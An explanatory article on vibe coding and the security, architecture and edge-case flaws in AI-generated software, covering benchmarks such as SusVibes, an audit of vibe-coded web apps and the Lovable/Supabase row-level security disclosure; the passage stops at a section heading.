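# What vibe coding tends to neglect: architecture, security and edge cases in AI-generated software

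## What is vibe coding, and what is it said to neglect?

In vibe coding, a person describes a program to an AI in ordinary language, tries the result and asks for changes until it works well enough, without reading the code. The AI is a large language model (LLM), which learns from enormous amounts of text, including code, and produces more of it on request. People with no programming background can build working applications this way. The standard objection is that these applications work in a demonstration but lack a sound internal structure, protection against misuse and sensible behaviour in unusual cases, which a demonstration does not test.

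Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February 2025. He described speaking his requests aloud to a coding tool, accepting every change it made and pasting error messages back in without comment. "I don't read the diffs anymore," he wrote (a diff is the list of lines that a change adds or removes). If a bug persisted, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He admitted that the code had grown beyond his usual comprehension, and called the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Fowler (2026), a software engineer who has written about program design for decades, considers "forget that the code even exists" the key phrase in the post. In the short definition *Vibe Coding*, Fowler attributes both the method's usefulness and its limits to forgetting the code.

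A year later, in a post reprinted in gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026), Karpathy wrote that the models of early 2025 were weak enough that people mostly vibe coded "fun throwaway projects, demos and explorations". By February 2026, he wrote, professionals increasingly worked through coding agents, though "with more oversight and scrutiny". These agents are AI models that can edit files, run programs and react to the results over many steps.

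By then Collins Dictionary had made "vibe coding" its Word of the Year for 2025, and Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, had noted in the documentation of a hobby audio project that he vibe coded one of its tools. Commercial use is harder to measure. Y Combinator, which invests in startups, reported in March 2025 that a quarter of the companies in its latest intake had codebases that were 95% AI-generated. The figure doesn't show how many of the founders also read the code.

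### Who reads the code

In AI-assisted programming, AI may write every line of the code, but a programmer still designs it, reads it and answers for it. Six weeks after Karpathy's post, Willison (2025) argued in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that if a person has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and could explain it to someone else, the result is ordinary software development. Simon Willison, a programmer who has published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments of his own, will not commit code to a repository, which stores a program's files and their history, unless he could explain exactly what the code does. A commit is one recorded change in that history.

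Fowler complains that many people now say "vibe coding" for what he calls agentic programming, where agents write all the code but a programmer reviews it and cares about its structure. Researchers also use the term broadly. Jha et al. (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, note Karpathy's original sense but adopt a broader one, in which natural language is the main interface and the amount of human review varies. A literature review, *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), describes a spectrum from "pure" vibe coding to workflows with tests and human reviewers.

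The distinction is blurry in practice too. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, studied videos of people working this way and found that they made quick, targeted checks of the code, though Karpathy's description suggests they would make none. Willison, by contrast, admits with some guilt in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026) that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for production systems, which other people depend on. He compares this to using another team's image-resizing service at the same company, whose code he would read only if something went wrong.

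Studies differ in how closely they measure vibe coding. Scoring a model's raw output comes fairly close, because no person repairs the code first. Researchers who count flaws in the AI-written code of professional projects are mostly measuring AI-assisted programming, so their results could overstate or understate the flaws in vibe-coded software. Review removes some flaws that a vibe coder would have shipped, but professional code is also larger and more entangled than a weekend project, so it has more places for flaws to arise.

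### The objection

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from engineers who use AI heavily. Addy Osmani, who wrote a book on AI-assisted development, says in *Agentic Engineering* (2026) that the pattern is always the same: "it demos great, then reality arrives". He means that trouble starts when someone tries to modify, scale or secure the program and finds that "nobody understands what the code is actually doing". He blames the lack of a design stage, saying that professionals decide on an architecture before prompting and vibe coders skip that step. Fowler says the software often shows "problems with maintainability, correctness, and security".

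Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made a similar case in March 2026. He argued that AI-generated code currently poses intolerable risks for many organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. He expected the business benefits to drive adoption anyway and wanted safeguards in place first, rather than a ban.

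In its strongest form, the argument is that every method of making software leaves things out, and programmers find many of the omissions by reading the code. Vibe coders skip this reading and check only how the software behaves. A missing safeguard or a bad structure does not change the behaviour the builder sees, so the method has no step that would reveal it before an attacker, an unlucky user or the next big change does.

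That argument combines three claims, each needing its own evidence. The simplest is that vibe-coded programs lack sound architecture, security and handling of edge cases. Anyone can check this by examining such programs, without comparing them to human-written code.

A stronger claim is that vibe-coded programs lack these things more than human code does. Critics have acknowledged that they had little evidence for this when they began to warn about it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes the OWASP Top 10, a list of the main risks to web applications. According to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, the 2025 edition rests on data covering nearly 3 million applications and a survey of 221 experts. Tanya Janca, its lead author, wanted to include vibe coding. In Stack Overflow's podcast *Making the OWASP top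 ten in the vibe code era* (2026), she recalls her colleagues replying that there was "literally zero data" in their data set to support it. They settled on an awareness item outside the ten, "Inappropriate Trust in AI Generated Code", and said openly that the data was missing.

The missing data does not show that AI code is as good as human code. Janca's team sorted flaws by CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of kinds of weakness. One entry, for example, is SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles database commands into an ordinary input field. A CWE label identifies the kind of hole in a program and leaves open whether a person, an AI or a copied snippet put it there. (A CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is something else: an entry in a register of specific published flaws in specific products. A one-off application that somebody vibe coded for a local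 business would normally never appear in that register, however many weaknesses it had.)

Human code is a low standard for comparison. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, called manually produced software "consistently vulnerable" in the same week as Chismon's warning. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* cites NCSC research which found that defects per line of code are broadly static, while the amount of source code in systems doubles every 42 months on average. If AI code had the same defect rate as human code, producing it faster would still increase the total number of defects.

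The remaining claim is that the user cannot tell when something is wrong. Fowler notes that errors in LLM-written software "may not be manifest to the user". Janca once asked an AI to convert 80 of her secure-coding examples into another programming language and ran out of time to review them all. At about number 64, in front of the client, she found that it had deleted her error handling. Every failure now displayed a stack trace, the program's internal record of where it broke, which is the kind of detail attackers look for. She spotted the fault at once because she could read the code, and she wondered aloud about people who cannot.

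Willison thinks that even the outward signs of care are no longer reliable. A repository with a hundred commits, a good introductory document and a full test suite (automatic checks that the program still does what it should) used to be evidence that somebody had taken trouble over it. He can now generate all of this in half an hour. He writes "I can't tell from looking at it" about the quality of such projects, including his own. He would rather know whether anyone has used the software for a couple of weeks.

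### Requirements that nobody states

Architecture is the set of decisions about a program's parts, data and boundaries that are hard to change later. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do or see what they should not. An edge case is an input or situation outside ordinary use, such as an empty field, a boundary value or two requests at the same moment. The three subjects overlap a good deal. The OWASP Top 10 for 2025, a list of web application security risks, ranks broken access control first, insecure design sixth and mishandling of exceptional conditions tenth.

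Critics of vibe coding keep naming architecture, security and edge cases together because all three consist largely of unstated requirements, things the software must do that the prompt does not mention and a demonstration does not reveal. Willison describes professional programming as balancing requirements "both explicit and implied". Ge, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models*, identify the same problem as a basic limit of the method, since loose instructions in plain language fail to convey nuanced requirements and architectural constraints.

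In a hypothetical example, several independent clinics in one town decide to share a website for appointments. The manager of one clinic, who has never programmed, types a single sentence into a vibe coding tool: "Build a website where patients can book, move and cancel appointments at any of our clinics, and where staff can see the day's schedule." The tool produces a site in a few minutes. The manager tests it by booking a slot as a made-up patient, moving it to Thursday, finding it on Thursday's schedule and cancelling it, and each step works.

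The manager has just run a functional test, which checks that a feature does what someone asked for, but not a security test, which checks that nobody can abuse it. One person made one correctly entered request at a time on the program's first day, and a badly built booking site can handle that as well as a good one.

The sentence specifies almost nothing about architecture, including whether the clinics share one database and whether someone who visits two clinics is one patient or two. An appointment might be stored as a fixed half-hour slot or as a start time with a length. The choice won't matter until one clinic introduces 45-minute visits and thousands of real bookings are already stored as half-hour slots. The rule that a slot holds only one patient could be written once, or in three slightly different copies on the booking, rescheduling and staff pages, so that a later fix to one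 copy misses the others. Engineers call this kind of damage structural erosion, in which a program gradually loses its clear structure as it grows and each further change becomes harder.

The security omissions are worse, because these are health appointments. The prompt does not specify that a receptionist at one clinic should not browse another clinic's patients. It also does not require the software to block a well-known trick, where a patient logs in properly, changes the booking number in the page's web address and reads a stranger's appointment. Preventing both requires access control, the checks on which user may read or change which data. A careful builder might add row-level security, which applies database rules to each record, so that a forgotten check on one page does not expose everyone's data. Somebody also has to decide what happens after 300 login attempts in one second, which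 Janca gives as an example of behaviour that should raise an alarm.

Then there are the edge cases, which any receptionist could list and the manager did not think to:

- Two patients press "Book" for the last slot at the same moment.
- A parent books for two children with one email address.
- A clinic closes for a day that already has twelve appointments.
- The service that sends confirmations fails halfway through a booking. Janca's advice for such failures is to undo the whole operation and begin again, but a program can just as easily leave a slot that is taken on one screen and free on another.

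Even with a prompt this short, the model may supply any of these things unasked, and often does. Willison trusts his coding agent to write a simple database query correctly without his checking it. Janca, who regularly asks AI for login forms to use as bad examples in her training, reports that the forms have improved, though she still rarely has to remove a safeguard to make one bad enough to use. How much the model adds unasked depends on the model itself and on its harness, the software and standing instructions that determine what a coding agent can see and do. Stating a requirement doesn't guarantee that the code will meet it, because the model can include the right check but implement it incorrectly.

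A human programmer given the same sentence would face the same gaps, but a competent one would probably ask the manager whether the clinics may see each other's patients, and would risk their reputation by guessing badly. Some agents also ask questions. If this one does not, the manager has no reason to suspect there was anything to ask.

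## How often does AI-generated code work but fail security tests?

The clinic manager checked that bookings worked, but a security test would have needed someone who already knew what could go wrong. Researchers measuring vibe coding have the same difficulty. They need many programming tasks where the code could contain a real vulnerability, each with a test that detects it. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws these from the public history of open-source software, where programmers have recorded vulnerabilities and their fixes. The result is SusVibes, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems) with 186 tasks covering 79 kinds of weakness from the CWE catalogue.

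### How SusVibes works

The researchers build and run each task as follows:

1. They pick a commit in which programmers repaired a known vulnerability, and they keep the tests that came with the repair. The old code fails these tests and the repaired code passes them, so they become the security tests.
2. They go back to the version just before the repair, when the feature worked but the hole was still open. The project's own tests of the feature become the functional tests.
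3. They have a coding agent delete the whole feature, including the faulty lines.
4. A separate agent looks at the gap and writes a request to fill it, in the style of a message from a user who wants the feature. Its instructions forbid any mention of security.
5. The agent under test receives the project and the request. It writes the feature, and it can run programs and revise its work for up to 200 steps.
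6. The researchers run both sets of tests on the result.

The request must not reveal the vulnerability, but it must be fair, so another agent checks that each line of the repaired code follows from it. If a line goes beyond the request, the researchers delete a larger part of the program and write a new request. They also run the functional and security tests on three versions of the project. Both sets must fail when the feature is missing, the old version must pass only the functional tests, and the repaired version must pass both sets.

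This filtering reduced about 20,000 records of repairs to 200 usable tasks. Five software engineers then read the security tests, because a test that came with one programmer's repair may reject a different but equally safe solution. They judged 6.5% of the tests too closely tied to the original code and thought another 44% might reject some unusual safe solutions. After they revised the tests, 186 tasks remained. The tasks come from 100 Python projects that average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions change 175 lines on average.

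Each agent received a standing instruction to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities, which the clinic manager's prompt did not include. Even when the researchers named the exact kind of weakness in advance, the best-performing agent's share of working and secure solutions rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

### From 57% working to 12% secure

Zhao and colleagues measure FuncPass, the share of all tasks on which the agent's first attempt passes the functional tests, and SecPass, the share on which it passes both the functional and the security tests. SecPass requires both because a feature that does nothing would be secure without being useful.

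SWE-agent, a freely available harness, produced the most working solutions when running Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Of 186 tasks, the pair produced working solutions for 106 (a FuncPass of 57.0%), and 22 of those were also secure (a SecPass of 11.8%). The other 84, about 79% of the working solutions, were vulnerable. SecPass is a share of all tasks, so the secure share of working solutions is higher, at about 21%.

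(Slightly different numbers, 61% working and 10.5% secure, still circulate. They come from the benchmark's first release, which had 200 tasks, as Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* recounts.)

The researchers tested four models in each of three harnesses. FuncPass ranged from 12.9% to 57.0% across the twelve combinations, while SecPass ranged only from 3.8% to 12.9%, so large differences in how often the code worked came with only modest differences in how often it was also secure. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the most working code in every harness. But on the tasks that all four models solved, its solutions were secure 18.3% of the time, compared with 30.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model at writing working code. This comparison covers few tasks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 of the 186 in any harness.

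Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent did worse on features that spanned several files. Its SecPass was 15.4% when the reference solution touched one file and 3.0% when it touched more than two. The 3.0% is one secure solution out of 33 tasks, so the exact size of that drop means little. The fall in working solutions, from 66.9% to 30.3%, is much better supported.

### A password check that answers too quickly

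One failed task concerns Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites. Django's `verify_password()` checks whether the password a visitor types matches the scrambled version on file, called a hash. Hashing is deliberately slow so that an attacker needs a long time to try millions of guesses.

Some accounts have no usable password, for instance because their owners sign in through an employer's system. No password guess can match, so the natural approach is to return "no match" immediately. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote code that does this, and it correctly rejects every guess.

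The flaw is a difference in response time. When someone tries a username that doesn't exist, Django still runs its slow password hash, so the response time doesn't reveal whether the account exists. The agent's version responds measurably faster for a real account with an unusable password than for a username that doesn't exist. An outsider can send a list of names, time the responses and identify the fast ones as real accounts. The secure version runs a fake password check and ignores the result, so both responses take about the same time.

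Zhao and colleagues note that a list of valid usernames helps with phishing and with trying out passwords stolen from other sites. On the clinics' booking site the username would probably be an email address, so anyone who learned that an address had an account would also learn that its owner was a patient. This is a small leak compared with an open database, but the manager could log in and out repeatedly without noticing it. A programmer reading the code might miss it too, because the early return looks like a sensible shortcut. Django's own programmers had made the same mistake, which is how it came to be in the benchmark.

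Another failure would be easier to catch by reading the code. A task from the library aiohttp-session asked for the code that keeps visitors logged in to a website. SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code that stored a login's maximum age and read its start time but never compared the two, so logins never expired. If a receptionist's login cookie (the small file that keeps a browser signed in) leaked from a shared computer, someone could still use it to open the clinic's schedule months later.

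### Newer models on the same tasks

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code, runs models newer than Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first SusVibes release and publishes a league table. In June 2026 its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* listed 21 pairs of harness and model, and the best SecPass was 24.0%. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives the scores of the models that had beaten that score by September, and Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* adds the result from November. The table shows a selection of these results, and its last column repeats the division above.

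| Harness and model | Published | Works | Works and is secure | Working solutions that are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | February 2026 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 85.9% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 71.7% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58.5% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57.1% |
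| Claude Code, Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 43.1% |

The row for Claude Opus 4.6 is the most discouraging for anyone who judges software by trying it, because its features worked far more often than Claude 4 Sonnet's but the working ones were just as likely to be vulnerable. Models have clearly improved since then. Of the 156 working solutions from Fable 5.1, 67 were also secure. Haynes, who works at Endor Labs, compares accepting such code because it passes functional tests to flipping a coin. He gives the example of Vyper, a compiler for blockchain programs, where the safe and unsafe versions differ in the order of two steps, copying a list's contents and recording its length. Both versions pass the project's functional tests.

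The drop in working solutions from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 probably has little to do with the newer model's coding ability. The fixes behind SusVibes are public, so a model may have read them in training. Endor Labs disqualifies any solution in which the agent got the known fix from the project's history, the web or the model's memory, and counts it as a failure on both measures. It disqualified 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had recalled the fix. The 43.1% in the last row describes only the remaining solutions, so it isn't reliable evidence of a further improvement on Fable 5.1.

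Whether to disqualify remembered fixes depends on what one wants to know. They don't show how an agent handles a trap it has not met before, but a clinic manager would be happy with a login page that the model remembered from a well-made project. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports scores both ways. Counting remembered fixes raises Claude Opus 5 from 32.4% to 46.4% SecPass, and Fable 5.1 from 37.4% to 41.3%. Even then, both models failed to produce a working and secure solution for more than half of the tasks.

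Endor Labs also leaves out a few tasks whose security tests require details an agent would be very unlikely to guess, which makes its scoring more lenient than the original. The company has a commercial reason to find AI code insecure, but it did not create the tasks or the tests, which anyone can download.

Each score reflects both the model and the harness it runs in. In *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026), Compagna ran Claude Fable 5 in two harnesses. It scored 29% SecPass in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and 19.6% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness.

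### Memory flaws and whole back ends

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SecureVibeBench* that starting a task from the version just before the repair has a weakness, because programmers usually introduced the flaw much earlier, when the project looked different and they were working on a different request. SecureVibeBench therefore goes back to the commit that introduced the flaw. To find that commit, the researchers searched each project's history for candidates, then ran a program that triggers the flaw on the versions before and after each one. They kept a candidate only if the flaw appeared between the two versions. From 4,993 recorded vulnerabilities, they ended up with 105 tasks.

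All 105 are in C or C++ and involve memory errors. These languages let a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved, which can corrupt neighbouring data or let an attacker take control. The flaws are serious because much of the internet's basic software is written in these languages, but a vibe-coded booking site would normally use a language that prevents most of them automatically.

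The best pair, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced working code for 46.7% of the tasks (49 solutions) and working code that was also secure for 23.8% (25 solutions). About half of the working solutions failed on security, a smaller share than in the original SusVibes runs. The two benchmarks differ in models, languages and kinds of flaw, so the gap between them has no simple explanation.

Chen and colleagues also looked for flaws that the original programmer had not made. They ran static analysis, which automatically inspects code for known bad patterns, on each solution and withheld the "secure" label if it raised a new alarm. This makes their standard stricter but partly unfair, because about half of the 120 flagged pieces of code they checked by hand turned out to be harmless. Such alarms affected only 4.9% of solutions, however, so removing the false ones would not change the results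 much.

BaxBench, which Vero and colleagues published in 2025, is closer to the clinic manager's project. The model writes an entire back end, the part of an application that runs on a server and handles the data, from scratch. It works from a plain-language description and a specification of the endpoints, the addresses at which the program accepts requests (such as one for booking a slot and one for cancelling it). The benchmark then runs functional tests on the code, followed by attacks that security experts designed for each scenario. BaxBench covers only 13 kinds of weakness, compared with 79 in SusVibes. It also gives the model a specification that the manager never wrote, so the model has less to guess.

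Recent tests by other groups give results in the same range as the SusVibes league table. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study that ran four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 200 tasks using two established benchmarks. Between 83% and 95% of the solutions worked, up from 44% to 61% for the previous generation. Between 24% and 36% both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose. Checkmarx, which sells application security, paid for the study but said it had no influence on the tests or the conclusions.

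The newest of these benchmarks, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks: writing a function, a file, or a change to a whole repository. Six current models usually wrote working code for these 450 tasks, but the code was rarely secure.

A 2021 study by Pearce and colleagues, still cited in this debate, found that about 40% of the code suggested by GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool for programmers, was vulnerable. The tasks averaged about 20 lines in a single file, and the researchers didn't test whether the suggestions worked. The study was an early warning, but the difference between its 40% and the 57.1% for Fable 5.1 is not evidence that AI code has become less secure over five years, because the tasks are now far harder and the newer figure counts only solutions that work.

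### What the percentages cannot show

Every task in SusVibes comes from a security mistake by a human programmer, so the first human attempts score zero out of 186 on the security tests. A low score for an AI agent is therefore weak evidence that agents are worse than human programmers. The same is true of SecureVibeBench, although it puts agents in the same position as the programmers who made each mistake. Nearly half of its tasks involve a buffer overflow in the memory a program sets aside as it runs. The programmers made this mistake every time, while only about 10% of the agents' solutions to those tasks both worked and repeated it. That figure is low partly because more than half of the solutions did not work at all.

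Because of the same selection, the figures are not a rate for AI-written code in general. Zhao and colleagues write that users who accept whatever passes the functional tests will be left with a vulnerability around 80% of the time, but that figure comes from the features in their benchmark and the models they tested. It doesn't measure the risk of a request to make the booking calendar green. But a booking site also needs logins, sessions and permission checks, which are the kind of feature the benchmark contains, and one hole among them may be enough to expose the patients' data.

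The benchmarks can count vulnerable code as secure. A SusVibes task has 3.5 security tests on average, and they check for the vulnerability that the original programmers fixed. A solution that avoids that vulnerability but has a different one passes.

The harder gap to fill is between adding a feature and building an application. A vibe coder starting from nothing is spared the difficulty of finding the right place for 175 new lines among 236,000. But existing code can also show an agent which security checks are needed. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, once had an error log that anyone on the network could read without logging in. Fable 5.1 avoided the flaw when it rebuilt the feature. According to Compagna's account of the session, the agent read the project's file-serving code, concluded that files served this way "bypass the view auth check", and put the log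 behind the existing login check. The clinics' website has no login check until the agent decides to write one, and no project history that hints at which patients' records should be kept apart.

SusVibes also evaluates only the agent's first attempt at one feature. The clinic manager would later ask for reminders, a waiting list and a page for a clinic that joins next year, and the agent could introduce or fix a vulnerability with each request.

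## What security flaws are found in vibe-coded applications that people use?

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 publicly accessible web applications written almost entirely by AI and found exploitable flaws in 182 of them. An audit of a finished application covers everything its owner asked for, whereas a benchmark stops after one feature.

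### Finding vibe-coded applications

Vibe-coded programs are not usually labeled as such, so Deng and colleagues searched GitHub, the largest public host of source code, for traces of two popular tools. Claude Code keeps its settings in a folder called `.claude/`, which people often publish with their code. Lovable, which builds applications from users' descriptions, writes its name into the pages it generates. The search found 74,800 projects. The researchers removed those that were tiny, enormous, barely documented or meant as tutorials, which left 38,078.

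To count as vibe-coded, a project needed a first commit made by an AI, and at least 90% of its commits and 90% of its lines also had to come from an AI, because a trace shows only that somebody used the tool at some point. The researchers could check this because the tools usually sign their commits, for instance with a line that names Claude as co-author. They chose 90% after inspecting projects on either side of that threshold. Below it, people had still written a meaningful part of the program's logic. A higher threshold would have excluded projects where people had only edited the introductory document or updated a library. In total, 9,041 applications met the criteria.

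This test checks who wrote the code but not whether anyone read it, which is what vibe coding in Karpathy's sense depends on. A professional who has Claude Code write and commit everything, but reads every line first, would also pass. Deng and colleagues think careful review is unlikely because the median application had 8,254 lines of code and the median time from first to last commit was 8.4 days. But a full-time programmer could read roughly a thousand lines a day, so the sample probably includes some AI-assisted programming as well as vibe coding.

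Of the 9,041 applications, 8,695 were web applications, and 984 of those had a working public address. The researchers drew their 200 at random from these 984. Some of the 200 may be hobby projects that only their makers visit, but others clearly held real data. One healthcare provider's platform exposed a large volume of customer information through broken access control, and a second flaw let an outsider run commands on its server and take full control of it.

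### Six flaws in a typical application

AI auditors read the code of each application and filed 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. Merging the duplicates and trying to confirm each flaw on the live site reduced these to 1,287 candidates. Two members of the research team examined every candidate by hand and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable. They also traced each flaw to the commit that introduced it, to make sure an AI had written it. To check for missed flaws, two outside security researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the reports, and they found nothing new.

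The 91.0% figure includes every application with at least one confirmed flaw of any severity. The median affected application had six flaws, and one in ten had twelve or more. The two authors used OWASP's rating method to class 219 flaws as critical and 561 as high, together 65.77% of the total, and 111 as low.

The table gives the six largest categories from the OWASP Top 10, with an example of what each could mean on the clinics' booking site.

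| Category | Flaws | Applications affected | On the booking site, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 64.0% | A patient opens a stranger's appointment |
| Injection | 199 | 54.0% | Text typed into the "reason for visit" box runs as a program in the receptionist's browser |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 51.5% | The staff login accepts a password that the agent put in for testing |
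| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 36.5% | The database stores passwords in readable form |
| Security misconfiguration | 108 | 36.5% | Error messages show visitors the program's internals |
| Supply chain failures | 73 | 28.0% | The site relies on an outdated library with a known hole |

The first three categories account for 60.2% of the flaws, and all three concern who can access an application and what they can do in it. Mishandled exceptions, the category closest to edge cases, account for 41 flaws, found in 16% of the applications.

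About 77% of the access control flaws were in back-end code, which runs on the server, so someone trying out the pages won't see them. In OWASP's data, 3.74% of applications have broken access control, compared with 64.0% here. Deng and colleagues report both figures but warn against comparing them directly, because the applications and detection methods differ so much.

Small applications had more flaws per line of code than large ones. The 15 applications with up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.13 flaws each, or 0.85 per thousand lines. The 24 with more than 20,000 lines averaged 12.38 flaws each, but only 0.22 per thousand lines. One plausible reason is that even the smallest application with user accounts needs a login, permissions and stored data, where most serious flaws arise, while much of the later code adds pages and styling. Another is that the auditors missed more flaws in the large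 applications, and a check on 20 applications is too small to rule that out. Deng and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume a vibe-coded application is safe because it has little code. But the total number of flaws matters more to users than the number per line, and the large applications had more in total.

The sample also covers only open-source projects from two tools, though the share of affected applications was similarly high for both. Claude Code, one of the auditing agents, had also written many of the applications, so the researchers paired it with GitHub Copilot running an OpenAI model.

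### How a harmless key can expose a whole table

The same form of broken access control recurs in applications built with Lovable and similar tools. It comes from how these applications access their data.

In a traditional web application, the browser sends its request to a program on a server, which checks who is asking and then queries the database. Applications built with Lovable often leave out that program and have the browser query the database directly. The database is usually hosted by a company called Supabase. According to *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025), the browser identifies itself with an "anon key", which the site gives to every visitor.

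Supabase designed this key to be public, so anyone can copy it from the site's traffic. It shows which project a request is for, but not who sent it. When someone logs in, the browser adds a second credential that proves who they are.

Suppose the clinics' site keeps its bookings in a table called `appointments`, where each row lists the patient, the clinic, the time and the reason for the visit. When a patient opens "My appointments", the page requests only that patient's rows from the database. But the request is sent from the browser, which the visitor controls. Anyone with a little technical knowledge can remove the patient filter and send `?select=*`, which selects every column and doesn't restrict the rows. Unless the database itself limits which rows a visitor can read, it returns every appointment at every clinic.

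Row-level security is what should object. It is a feature of PostgreSQL, the open-source database that Supabase uses, and as DeepStrike (2025), a security testing company, explains, Supabase relies on it heavily. The following rule, adapted from one that Palmer gives for a to-do list, protects the clinics' table:

```sql
ALTER TABLE appointments ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY "Patients see their own appointments"
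ON appointments FOR SELECT
TO authenticated
USING ( (SELECT auth.uid()) = patient_id );
```

The first line switches on row-level security, which stops ordinary visitors from reading anything until a rule allows it. The rest creates a rule for reading (`SELECT`) that applies to logged-in users (`authenticated`). For each row, the database compares the logged-in user's ID, `auth.uid()`, with the row's patient ID and returns the row only if they match.

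The visitor can now send the same request with the same key and get only their own appointments. Someone who hasn't logged in gets an empty list. Without those few lines, the key gives access to the whole table, but the site looks the same to its owner. The manager who logs in as a made-up patient sees that patient's bookings either way, because the page requests only those.

A rule can also exist but protect nothing. Palmer warns against `USING (true)`, a condition that every row meets. The clinics' site could easily end up with one. New patients need to see which slots are free before they have an account, so the agent might let everyone read `appointments`. But row-level security allows or refuses access to whole rows, so a visitor who can see that the 10:30 slot is taken may also be able to read the patient's name and the reason for the visit. Fixing this means changing the architecture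 as well as the security rules, by keeping the taken times in one table that everyone can read and the patients' details in another.

The rule above doesn't cover staff either. To limit receptionists to their own clinic's patients, the database needs a record of who works where and a rule that checks it. Booking, moving and cancelling appointments change the table, so they need their own rules. If one of those is too loose, a stranger could cancel everybody's appointments. Only someone who knows how the clinics work can say what these rules should be.

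When Palmer wrote his advisory in 2025, Supabase turned on row-level security automatically for tables created by clicking through its dashboard, but not for tables created with database commands, which a coding agent would normally use.

### Who is responsible for the missing rule?

On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer was looking at Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. By changing one request, he obtained the email addresses of about 500 of its users. Palmer works in developer relations at Replit, which sells a rival application builder. Palmer (2025) writes in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that Lovable first denied the problem on X, then deleted its posts and temporarily took the site down.

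Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script to check 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase. It visited each home page, recorded every request the page made to an outside database and tried the `?select=*` trick on each one. In 170 projects, about 10.3%, the rules were missing or too weak. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services such as Google Maps, which a thief could use at the owner's expense.

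Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March, and the company confirmed receipt three days later. On 14 April an engineer at Palantir, a data analysis company, independently found the same weakness and showed on X that he could extract people's debts and home addresses. Ten days later Lovable released a security scan, which Palmer considered inadequate. On 24 May he went back to Linkable. The site now had rules for users who had logged in, but when he removed his login credential from the request, the database let him read everything as an anonymous visitor. It also let him add a record for himself that was already marked as paid.

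Palmer published the flaw on 29 May as CVE-2025-48757. Spain's national cybersecurity institute lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-48757*, 2025). The US government's register marks it as "Disputed" and records Lovable's objection that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application" (NVD, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, 2025).

Lovable doesn't seem to dispute that strangers could read the data, only whose mistake it was. The company has a point, because an access rule records who should see what, and no tool can determine whether these clinics are branches of one practice or competitors who share a website. Palmer's complaint is mainly that builders aren't secure by default. If a table starts closed, the site visibly fails until somebody decides who may read it, whereas a site with an open table works on the first day, so nobody has a reason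 to ask who can read the data.

Deng and colleagues side more with Palmer. They describe a mismatch in which the agent does most of the design and building, but responsibility stays with a user who often cannot judge either. Linkable is also a problem for Lovable's position because, by Palmer's account, a Lovable employee maintained the site, and the rules were still wrong two months after the first warning. The register entry does not settle any question of law. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Lovable-Apps* that in the European Union, exposed personal data can be a breach that an organisation must report within 72 hours of learning of it. In practice, the clinics would therefore have to act whatever Lovable's terms say.

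Lovable has also had a flaw in its own platform, which customers could not have prevented by writing better rules. In April 2026 a researcher showed that outsiders could read the source code of other people's projects and their conversations with the AI. The Stack's *Lovable spews user data* reports that the company had originally made the chats of "public" projects visible on purpose, stopped doing so in December 2025 and accidentally made them visible again in February. Lovable first called the exposure intentional, then blamed its documentation and its bug-reporting partner, and finally made a partial apology, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. Some of the exposed code contained database credentials, which are more dangerous than the anon key because a secret credential can bypass row-level security.

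### Data exposed by mistake and data meant to be public

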